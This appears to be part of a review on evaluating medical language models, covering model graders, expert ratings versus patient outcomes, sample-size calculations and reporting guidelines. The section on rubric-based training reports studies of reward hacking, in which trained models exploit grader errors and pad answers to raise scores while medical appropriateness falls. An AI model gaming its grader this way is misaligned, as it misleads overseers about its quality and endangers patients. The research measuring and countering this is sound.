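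Like human raters, a model grader that compares two answers may favour one position. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and count a preference only if the same answer wins both times. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used this check while training a medical model. Whenever eight answers to a question had identical scores, they split the answers into four pairs and had a grader compare each pair in both orders. Of the 3,388 pairs from 847 such groups, only 120 produced a consistent winner. The longer answer won in 60 of these and the shorter answer in the other 60, so length didn't seem to decide the result.

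The check takes little effort, so there is little reason to omit it. But it can't catch an error that doesn't depend on the order of the answers. For example, a grader that fails to recognise the danger of ibuprofen will choose answer A both times.

The obvious precaution against self-preference is to use a grader from a different model family than the models it grades. This helps only to the extent that the families make different mistakes, so a sample labelled by physicians is still necessary.

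### When the rubric becomes the training target

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of repetitions, the model can learn any behaviour that earns points, including exploiting the grader's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

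In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a weak grader contributes to reward hacking. They trained a small model on about 12,500 medical questions and had three stronger models check the credits it earned. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three checkers rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% at the end. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

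Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the checkers on 83% of medical criteria, which would have looked acceptable in an ordinary validation study. Training then produced more and more answers of the kind GPT-4o-mini misjudged. Both graders gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, treated something implied as stated, and accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the right claim.

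Training with a stronger grader didn't fully solve the problem. Graders with the rubric still preferred the trained model's answers, while graders without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, examined this reversal in more detail. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. *Coverage* was its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the kind of score the training was meant to raise. *Appropriateness* was its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The training never used these separate criteria.

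| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of its criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained on one overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Trained with the proposed remedy, ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

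The trained model would have appeared to improve if judged on coverage alone. The researchers detected the decline by scoring separate criteria and by running blind comparisons without a rubric, with each pair shown in both orders. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original model in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. Part of this preference resulted from the test's design, because the graders were told to consider unnecessary verbosity and the trained model wrote four times as much.

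The incentive was visible even before training. When the researchers edited answers to 300 cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the training score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice, such as "do not take ibuprofen", lowered it by only 0.9.

ProRubric tries to remove this incentive. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

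The remedy recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points and improved coverage, but appropriateness remained far below its original level. Of the two graders that worked without a rubric, one rated the result better than the untrained model and the other did not. Asking the grader for one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric, so the groups and failure clauses may not be essential. Training the model to imitate good example answers led to an even higher appropriateness score (66.3) and raised the HealthBench score by 9 points, but it lowered scores on medical and scientific exams.

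Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up criteria. The table partly supports the second explanation, because regrouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the decline. The rest is unexplained. Length alone is an unlikely cause, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. All these results come from small models, and a model scored the answers on both measures. No physician read the new answers, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

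ConRub-Med changes how the criteria are written and scored. Three models from different companies each generate 20 to 30 criteria for a question, and a fourth keeps only those that appear in all three lists. The grader then gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Under a yes/no criterion such as "advises against ibuprofen", an answer that recommends the drug and one that doesn't mention it both score 0, whereas ConRub-Med gives the recommendation −1.

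With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 6.3 to 39.0 on HealthBench Hard. Scoring wrong content separately accounted for 3.7 points of the gain, and the pairwise comparisons for another 2.6. The trained model also wrote the shortest answers of the versions compared, which is a good sign. But its scores on five other medical tests changed by less than 5 points, and one fell. The HealthBench gain may reflect better advice that exams don't measure, or another case of a model learning what rubrics reward. Zhu and colleagues didn't have clinicians compare the answers before and after training, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

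Developers can catch some of these problems by checking the scores of individual conversations as well as the average. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of training aimed at rubric points that the team's medical model had missed. The round raised the model's score on HealthBench Professional from 0.50 to 0.60, but scores on a subset of conversations fell by an average of 0.25, and the team discarded the round. Some conversations will score lower after any training, partly by chance, so a developer has to read the answers to find out whether they really got worse.

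### Which judgements still need clinicians

Model graders do best when a criterion names something that is either in the text or not. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models voted on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. The vote agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The intervals overlap, so the models were at least comparable to a single physician but may not have been better. Unlike in the German study, the vote did better than any single model.

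Narrow criteria also help with more sensitive subjects. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) developed seven yes/no questions about replies to users with psychosis, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. Two people applied the questions to 64 replies and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80. Against their consensus ratings, the best model reached 0.75 and the weakest 0.56. The best model was probably further behind the two people than these figures suggest, because agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with one person.

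Language models are less promising for broad safety ratings. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four language-model graders with three experts on replies to 1,000 counselling conversations. For guidance and informativeness, the graders and experts ranked nine models similarly, with ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95. For safety, the ICCs ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. The graders also scored replies higher than the experts did, especially on empathy, where GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale.

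Agreement on safety may be low partly because the experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference to detect. The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they gave 70 scores to each set of ten replies in 5 to 10 minutes, or less than nine seconds per score. The graders may therefore still be able to judge safety, but the study gives no reason to trust them to do so alone.

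On this evidence, a model can reasonably check whether an answer warns against ibuprofen or says to call the clinic, provided that physicians have validated its grading on similar answers. Clinicians still need to decide which criteria belong on the list. The two medical experts in the ConRub-Med study considered 99.3% of the criteria relevant, but that doesn't show that the list is complete. The study keeps a criterion only if all three models propose it, so it discards any danger that only one model proposed.

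Clinicians also need to read some answers without the rubric, because it may not cover a serious omission or an unusual danger. They should do this again whenever a developer has trained a model against the grader, since the earlier validation may no longer apply. Model graders rarely abstain, so developers need another way to choose which answers to send for review. They could send those on which graders from different model families disagree, but they also need a random sample to find the errors the graders share.

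## Do expert ratings predict what happens when the answers are used?

Clinicians and model graders both score a text, but whether the text helps or harms depends on what its reader does next. Answer B protects the patient on warfarin only if the patient reads the warning and calls the clinic. Answer A does no harm if a pharmacist refuses to sell the ibuprofen. A real patient might also forget to mention the warfarin, and then nothing in the question would prompt the warning.

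A rating could predict what happens in use in three different senses:

1. People who get better-rated advice are more likely to take the right action, such as going to hospital when they need to.
2. Their health is better afterwards.
3. If experts rate one model above another, the first also does better when people use it.

Researchers have tested the first two, mostly indirectly, and have hardly tested the third.

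### When members of the public use a model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in written medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

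| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

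In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

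Participants also left out some of the correct conditions that the models suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The practical problem is smaller than the fall from about 95% to 34% suggests, because a patient doesn't need to know the name of a brain haemorrhage to call an ambulance. Accuracy on the level of care fell by only about 12 points from the models' average of 56.3%. But participants who used a model still chose no better than those without one, and all the groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The participants weren't ill, which may have made them less careful, and the models date from 2024.

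This study tests whether accuracy on a complete written case predicts correct action, since nobody rated the models' answers. Expert ratings of answers to complete written cases probably have the same weakness, because the raters also assume that the patient has supplied the important facts and will understand the reply.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the same data to estimate how much a more realistic test could help. Accuracy in naming conditions fell from 95% to 83% when single messages written by patients replaced the doctors' descriptions, to 64% in full conversations, and to 34% when the participants gave the final answer. They conclude that better test questions and conversations could reveal the first 31 points of the loss, but only studies of people's decisions could reveal the last 30.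 They acknowledge that the size of each drop depends on the order of the calculation. The last drop also depends partly on the model, which can make its most important advice easier or harder to pick out.

Bean and colleagues had language models play the participants, which is cheaper than recruiting people but proved a poor substitute. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their success on a given scenario was only weakly related to real participants' success in choosing a level of care, and unrelated to real participants' success in naming conditions.

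People with medical training may benefit much more from a model than the British public did. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The trial had only 68 students and a few difficult cases, so it doesn't show how much of that difference comes from training.

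### When the raters have seen the patient

Expert reviewers usually know only what someone wrote down about a case. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each patient, got feedback from a language model, and revised the plan if they agreed with the feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the model's advice did not affect anyone's care.

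The physician later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which, but a software error limited this blinded comparison to 491 patients. Three academic physicians also judged a sample of the plans from the written notes alone.

The academic physicians rated the revised plans more favourably, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory results showed that the feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add negative tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection. The feedback didn't significantly increase the number of cases they would have found.

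Judged by the academic ratings alone, the study would have looked like a success. A reviewer can check whether a plan fits the notes but can't see a symptom that the health worker missed. This may partly explain the favorable ratings, but it can't fully explain them, because the academic physicians also had the on-site physician's notes. They may also have valued a thorough plan more highly than colleagues who work in the clinics do.

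The health workers also did little to filter out bad advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Yet they overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful, so their satisfaction was no better a guide than the academic ratings.

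### Two studies of AI Consult in Kenya

To find out whether better-rated care leads to better health, researchers have to let the advice affect treatment and follow the patients. Two studies did this at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see patients on their own. A tool called AI Consult runs GPT-4o in the background as they type their notes. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

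*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with patient outcomes as its main measure. Both studies gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians.

| | First study | Later trial |
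|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Expert ratings with AI Consult | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high for diagnosis, 1.71 for treatment plan |
| Outcome measured | Not feeling better after about a week | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| With AI Consult | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Without | 4.3% | 2.0% |

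(The two groups in the first study actually add up to 39,579 visits, so the headline figure may contain a transposed digit.)

In the first study, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement like this tends to hide differences between groups, so it is unlikely to explain the lower error rates with the tool.

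Neither study found a significant difference in patients' health. In the first, about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The later trial lost very few patients to follow-up, but its researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The adjustment matters a great deal because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

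The ratings may also have exaggerated the improvement in care, because the experts judged written records and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the first study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. In the later trial, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the experts may have been partly rating the model's own text. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in measures that depend less on how a note reads: correct antibiotic use for fever, antimalarial prescribing and new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, however.

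Clinicians also often did not fully follow advice that experts rated highly. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts in the later trial and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The experts thought that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A high expert rating is therefore a weak guide to whether a busy clinician will act on the advice. In an extreme case from the first study, an infant with low blood oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The clinician may never have seen them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible.

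Outcome measures also have weaknesses. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. The benefit of such a diagnosis could easily take more than 14 days to appear. The trial also counted missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions as treatment failures. The same six physicians who rated the notes judged these, so the outcome wasn't fully independent of expert opinion.

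Patients' behavior after a visit can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. In the first study, 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after a visit in which a physician judged some of the medicines inappropriate, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were content if they got the medicines they felt they needed. For example, a patient may be satisfied with an unnecessary antibiotic.

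OpenAI funded the first study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote the paper. Researchers from outside Penda led the later trial, with some Penda staff as co-authors, and the Gates Foundation funded it. Both studies found better ratings, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from the first team's interests.

### Does the better-rated model do better in use?

The trials in Nigeria and Kenya compared people who had a model's help with people who did not. This kind of trial could show that the help is useful without showing whether a hospital should choose the top-ranked model.

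Bean and colleagues compared three models by accuracy, not by expert ratings. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. When participants used the models, the published test statistics imply that all three groups scored within about two points of the control group, so most of GPT-4o's lead disappeared. Command R+ was the least accurate of the three at naming relevant conditions when working alone, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversations with participants, a difference that could be due to chance. These results show that a large lead in tests of the model alone can mostly disappear when people use it, but three old models are too few to establish how well rankings carry over.

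Experts who rate finished answers also don't have to wait for them. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, and Korom and colleagues report that speed mattered more than the advantages of slower reasoning models. If feedback arrived after the clinician had explained the treatment to the patient, changing the plan was awkward. A slower model could therefore get better ratings but prevent fewer errors.

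AI Consult can run on any model, so a clinic network could test whether expert ratings predict what happens in practice by giving half its clinicians a highly rated model and the other half a lower-rated one. Researchers could then compare tests ordered, drugs prescribed and alerts followed, which change more often than deaths or hospital admissions.

### Why ratings can also be too low

An answer that scores low for completeness may still start a useful conversation. In Bean and colleagues' study, some participants supplied missing symptoms later, and some steered a model away from a mistake. On average, however, longer conversations were less accurate than single messages, so raters can't assume that follow-up questions will fix a poor first answer. Newer models may be better at asking follow-up questions.

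The format of a test can also make a model look worse. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared a more natural prompt with a constrained one, which told models to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if they would normally ask a question first. Five models chose the right level of urgency in 70.1% of the natural responses and 63.6% of the constrained ones. An expert who rates answers to constrained prompts may therefore be judging weaker advice than patients would get.

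Clinicians can also learn from repeated advice. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who couldn't. This suggests that clinicians who saw the alerts began to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Rating a single alert would not measure this benefit.

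Raters and users also notice different errors. An expert's low rating is a useful warning when it reflects a mistake that a lay reader would trust and follow. But a local clinician may notice a problem that the expert can't. Penda's clinicians asked for advice that took account of locally available drugs, and only 29 of the 108 physicians who rated the first study's visits were from Kenya. A physician abroad may approve of a drug that the clinic doesn't stock.

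## How many raters, cases and votes does a sound study need?

Even with 9,691 patients, the later trial in Kenya could not rule out a modest benefit from AI Consult. Few hospitals can run a trial that large to choose between two models, so most will have to rely on ratings. A hospital can use one study to find out which of two models its doctors prefer and which gives fewer dangerous answers. The number of raters, cases and votes it needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect, how many votes each clinician casts, and how rare the dangerous answers are.

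### Votes

Researchers usually plan for 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two models that are equally good. If one model's true win rate is p, the number of votes needed is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a win rate of 55%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0025, or about 780 votes.

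| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 65% | 108 | 85 |

A study needs roughly four times as many votes to detect a lead half as large. MOOVE, with about 340 votes per pair of models, can detect a win rate of about 58%, while MedArena, with 24, can reliably detect only a win rate of about 77% or more. Ties raise the number of votes needed further. If clinicians declare a tie in 30% of pairs and the analyst drops the ties, the hospital needs about 1,120 votes to end up with 780 usable ones.

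The hospital should first decide the smallest lead that would change its choice. If the less popular model costs half as much, a 55% win rate may not change that choice, and 190 votes would be enough to detect a lead that would.

### Why repeated votes count for less

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. But a clinician who likes short answers will keep voting for the more concise model, so that clinician's twentieth vote adds less information than a first vote from somebody else. The *design effect* is the factor by which this increases the number of votes needed:

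design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of votes per clinician, and r is the correlation between votes from the same clinician. The correlation is 0 if one clinician's votes are no more alike than votes from different clinicians, and 1 if each clinician always votes for the same model. With 20 votes per clinician and an r of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The hospital then needs about 1,530 votes from 76 clinicians instead of 780 independent votes.

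Asking fewer clinicians for more votes each is a poor way to reach that number, because the design effect grows with every extra vote per clinician. With the same r, 40 clinicians would each have to cast about 740 votes. Twenty clinicians could not supply the equivalent of more than 400 independent votes, however many they cast.

Votes on the same question also tend to agree. If one model gets a drug dose wrong, most clinicians will choose the other, and the tenth vote on that question adds little to the first. For these votes, r is in effect the agreement between clinicians corrected for chance, so it is usually much higher than 0.05. When every clinician casts the same number of votes and every question receives the same number, the two effects add up:

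design effect = 1 + (votes per clinician − 1) × r for clinicians + (votes per question − 1) × r for questions

The next table assumes 20 votes per clinician and an r of 0.05 for clinicians and 0.3 for questions. Each row is equivalent to 780 independent votes.

| Votes per question | Design effect | Votes | Questions | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1,530 | 1,530 | 76 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1,760 | 880 | 88 |
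| 3 | 2.55 | 2,000 | 670 | 100 |
| 8 | 4.05 | 3,170 | 400 | 160 |

Collecting one vote per question requires the fewest votes, but the hospital then can't measure agreement between raters. With two votes per question it can, and the study needs about 15% more votes in total but more than 40% fewer questions.

Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 votes from at least 736 clinicians, or about 36 votes each. If r were 0.05, the same calculation would make these equivalent to about 9,700 independent votes for a pooled result such as how often the longer answer wins. The true figure is probably lower, because a few raters usually cast a large share of the votes, which increases the design effect.

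### Failures

Dangerous answers are harder to study because most answers aren't dangerous. If one model fails on 6% of questions and the other on 3%, the number of answers needed from each model is

n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p is their average. This gives about 750 answers per model, of which about 45 from the first model and 22 or 23 from the second would fail. To distinguish 1% from 0.5%, the hospital would need about 4,700 answers per model.

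Giving both models the same questions can reduce these numbers if the models tend to fail on the same ones. For example, if both models fail on the same 2% of questions, about 430 questions are enough to distinguish a 6% failure rate from a 3% one, as long as the analyst compares the models question by question.

Raters' mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose each clinician correctly judges 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe ones. Most answers are safe, so false alarms raise the apparent failure rates from 6% and 3% to 10.4% and 7.7%, and the hospital needs about 1,770 answers per model instead of 750. It can avoid most of this increase by having two clinicians judge each answer and a third decide when they disagree. If the clinicians make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99% of the time, and about 880 answers per model are enough. The study with 880 questions and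 two votes per question would therefore answer both of the hospital's questions if it added about 170 judgements to settle disagreements.

Many published studies are much smaller. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* put 61 questions to five chatbots and detected no overall difference in safety, although all five gave some unsafe or potentially misleading answers. With 61 answers per model, a comparison of two models has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly as large as the gap between 3% and 19%. The paper rightly warns that its results don't establish equal safety.

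### When nobody finds a failure

A model with no observed failures may still be dangerous. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

On MOOVE, none of 41 answers about general surgery failed on accuracy or harmlessness, and Elhassan and colleagues call the specialty a "safe haven". By the rule of three, though, its true failure rate could be as high as about 7%. If the rate were 3.6%, as they report for 2,084 answers about reproductive health, a sample of 41 answers would still have a 22% chance of containing no failures.

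The rule applies to any rare event. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* reports that none of five models refused any of 20 questions. For each model, this is compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 14%. (The rule gives 15% because it is less exact for small samples.) Pooling the five models gives no refusals in 100 answers, but these are not 100 independent tests, since all the models received the same 20 questions.

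To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a study needs about 300 answers with no failures. To show that it is below 0.1%, the study needs about 3,000. Expert ratings alone are therefore an expensive way to show that dangerous answers are very rare.

### Another rater or another case?

*Generalizability theory* helps researchers decide whether to spend their money on more raters or more cases. It splits the variation in scores into differences between cases, differences in raters' leniency (level noise), and the *interaction* between rater and case (pattern noise). If every rater scores every case, the uncertainty in a model's average score is

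error variance = V(cases) / number of cases + V(raters) / number of raters + V(interaction) / (cases × raters)

where each V is the variance from that source. More cases reduce the first and third terms, and more raters reduce the second and third. Another case is therefore the better purchase when V(cases) divided by the number of cases is larger than V(raters) divided by the number of raters.

Borgohain and Mariathas applied this framework to the HealthBench labels, but their analysis did not separate differences between cases from the interaction. The rough calculation described earlier separates them and gives variances of about 0.068 for cases, 0.004 for raters' general leniency and 0.108 for the interaction, which also includes effects of the occasion. The table shows the resulting standard error of a model's pass rate, in percentage points.

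| Design | Ratings | Standard error | Standard error without leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 3 raters for each | 300 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 cases, 6 raters for each | 600 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 200 cases, 3 raters for each | 600 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 600 cases divided among 20 raters | 600 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

If the hospital wants to know a model's actual pass rate, doubling the raters helps more than doubling the cases, because with only three raters, one lenient person can shift the whole result. With these variances, adding a rater helps more than adding a case once there are more than about 16 cases per rater. If the hospital only wants to compare two models and the same raters score both, their leniency affects both models equally and cancels out, so adding cases helps more. The last design is best for both purposes because not every rater has to score every case.

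Those figures hold only where raters differ little in leniency. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one of the three psychiatrists scored boundaries well over a point lower, on average, than the other two. Differences that large produce a standard error of about half a point on the five-point scale, and rating more answers would not reduce it. Even a comparison between models needs several raters, because clinicians can differ in which model they favour as well as in how strictly they score.

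### A protocol

The hospital could run its study in the following order.

1. Draw most of the questions at random from those that doctors or patients really send, so that the results apply to ordinary use. Add a separate set of rare, dangerous cases, because a random sample will contain too few of them.
2. Before anyone sees an answer, write down the criteria, the score that counts as a failure and the planned analysis, so that nobody can later choose a definition that favours one model.
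3. Have the clinicians score about 50 pilot answers and discuss their disagreements, because it is still easy to reword an unclear anchor at this stage. The pilot also provides estimates of r for the sample-size calculation. Leave these answers out of the main study, since the clinicians have already discussed them.
4. Assign the pairs to clinicians at random, randomise which answer appears on the left and hide the models' names, so that neither position nor reputation favours one model.
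5. Collect a vote and separate scores for each criterion, because a vote doesn't show whether the winning answer was acceptable. Ask half the clinicians to vote first and the other half to score first, since the first judgement can influence the second.
6. After a few weeks, show each clinician two of the same pairs again, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from clinicians who change their minds.
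7. Publish failure rates by criterion and specialty next to any ranking, because a high rank can hide a dangerous weakness in one area.

Clinicians in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds per pair. At that pace, each clinician would need about 47 minutes to judge 20 pairs and two repeats. The 88 clinicians would produce 176 repeated votes. If 85% of these matched the original vote, the margin of error for that percentage would be about 5 percentage points.

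The dangerous cases added in the first step can distort the overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the hospital's 700 ordinary questions and 20% of its 180 dangerous ones. Its failure rate over all 880 questions is 5.7%, but if dangerous cases make up only 3% of what people really ask, its failure rate in ordinary use is about 2.5%. The hospital should publish the two rates separately and weight each by its share of real questions in any overall figure.

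Results by specialty will be much less precise than the overall result. Dividing 880 questions equally among ten specialties leaves 88 answers per model in each, so a specialty without failures could still have a true failure rate of 3.4%. Five criteria and ten specialties also produce 50 possible comparisons between the models, and two or three are likely to look significant by chance. A striking failure rate in one specialty is a good reason to collect more cases there before drawing a conclusion.

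### What the guidelines require

Three sets of guidelines cover studies of this kind. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) proposes QUEST, which gives advice on how to run an evaluation. The other two are checklists of what authors should report. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical research with language models in general. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence.

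| | QUEST | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | At least 130 for clinical uses, 100 for education | No item on justifying the number | Report how the authors chose it |
| Raters | 6 for clinical uses, 4 for education | Report qualifications and background | Report number and characteristics |
| Instructions | Train all raters and give them a written guide | Report the instructions | Describe the evaluation process |
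| Agreement | Revise and repeat until kappa is, for example, 0.7 | Report it | No separate item |
| Blinding | Recommended | No item | Report whether raters were blinded |
| Harm | One of five principles | Report the types of errors | Report how the study checked for harmful answers |

QUEST based its numbers on the 75th percentile of sample sizes in the 142 studies it reviewed, not on a power calculation, so they reflect past practice rather than the sample size a study needs. Most of those studies had 100 answers or fewer, and studies of clinical decision support had the lowest median number of raters despite the risks. With 130 answers per model, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of about 3% and 12%, but would usually miss one between 3% and 6%. QUEST recommends six raters for clinical uses, but one of its worked examples gives the minimum as seven.

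When dangerous answers are rare, even accurate raters can fall far below the kappa target of 0.7, as Gwet's formula shows. Repeating the exercise until they reach it may teach them to agree without making them better at finding errors. Discussion is useful in a pilot, but the published agreement should come from new answers that the raters scored independently.

TRIPOD-LLM and CHART are easier to satisfy, because a weak study can comply by describing its weaknesses. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* followed CHART where its records allowed. It compared four chatbots on 15 questions and states that the researchers did no power calculation. This disclosure helps readers, but 15 questions are too few to find uncommon failures. Gallifant and colleagues and Huo and colleagues all point out that their checklists are not tools for judging a study's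 quality.

Authors can also follow a framework only in part. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, describes itself as closely aligned with QUEST, but it considered safety and harm only indirectly, through ratings of correctness.

### How often studies comply

The most detailed audit, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), checked 246 radiology papers published between November 2022 and December 2024 against items from TRIPOD-LLM and a similar checklist. All the papers named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version, 41.1% gave the full prompts, and 22.8% stated how many times the researchers had put each question to the model. Of the 47 papers that compared a model with human readers, 20 reported whether and how those readers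 were blinded.

Reporting did not clearly improve after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist first appeared online in July 2024. The share of papers that included their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence that the checklist doesn't work, because the audit covers only five months after its release, and many of the later papers were probably already finished or under review when it came out.

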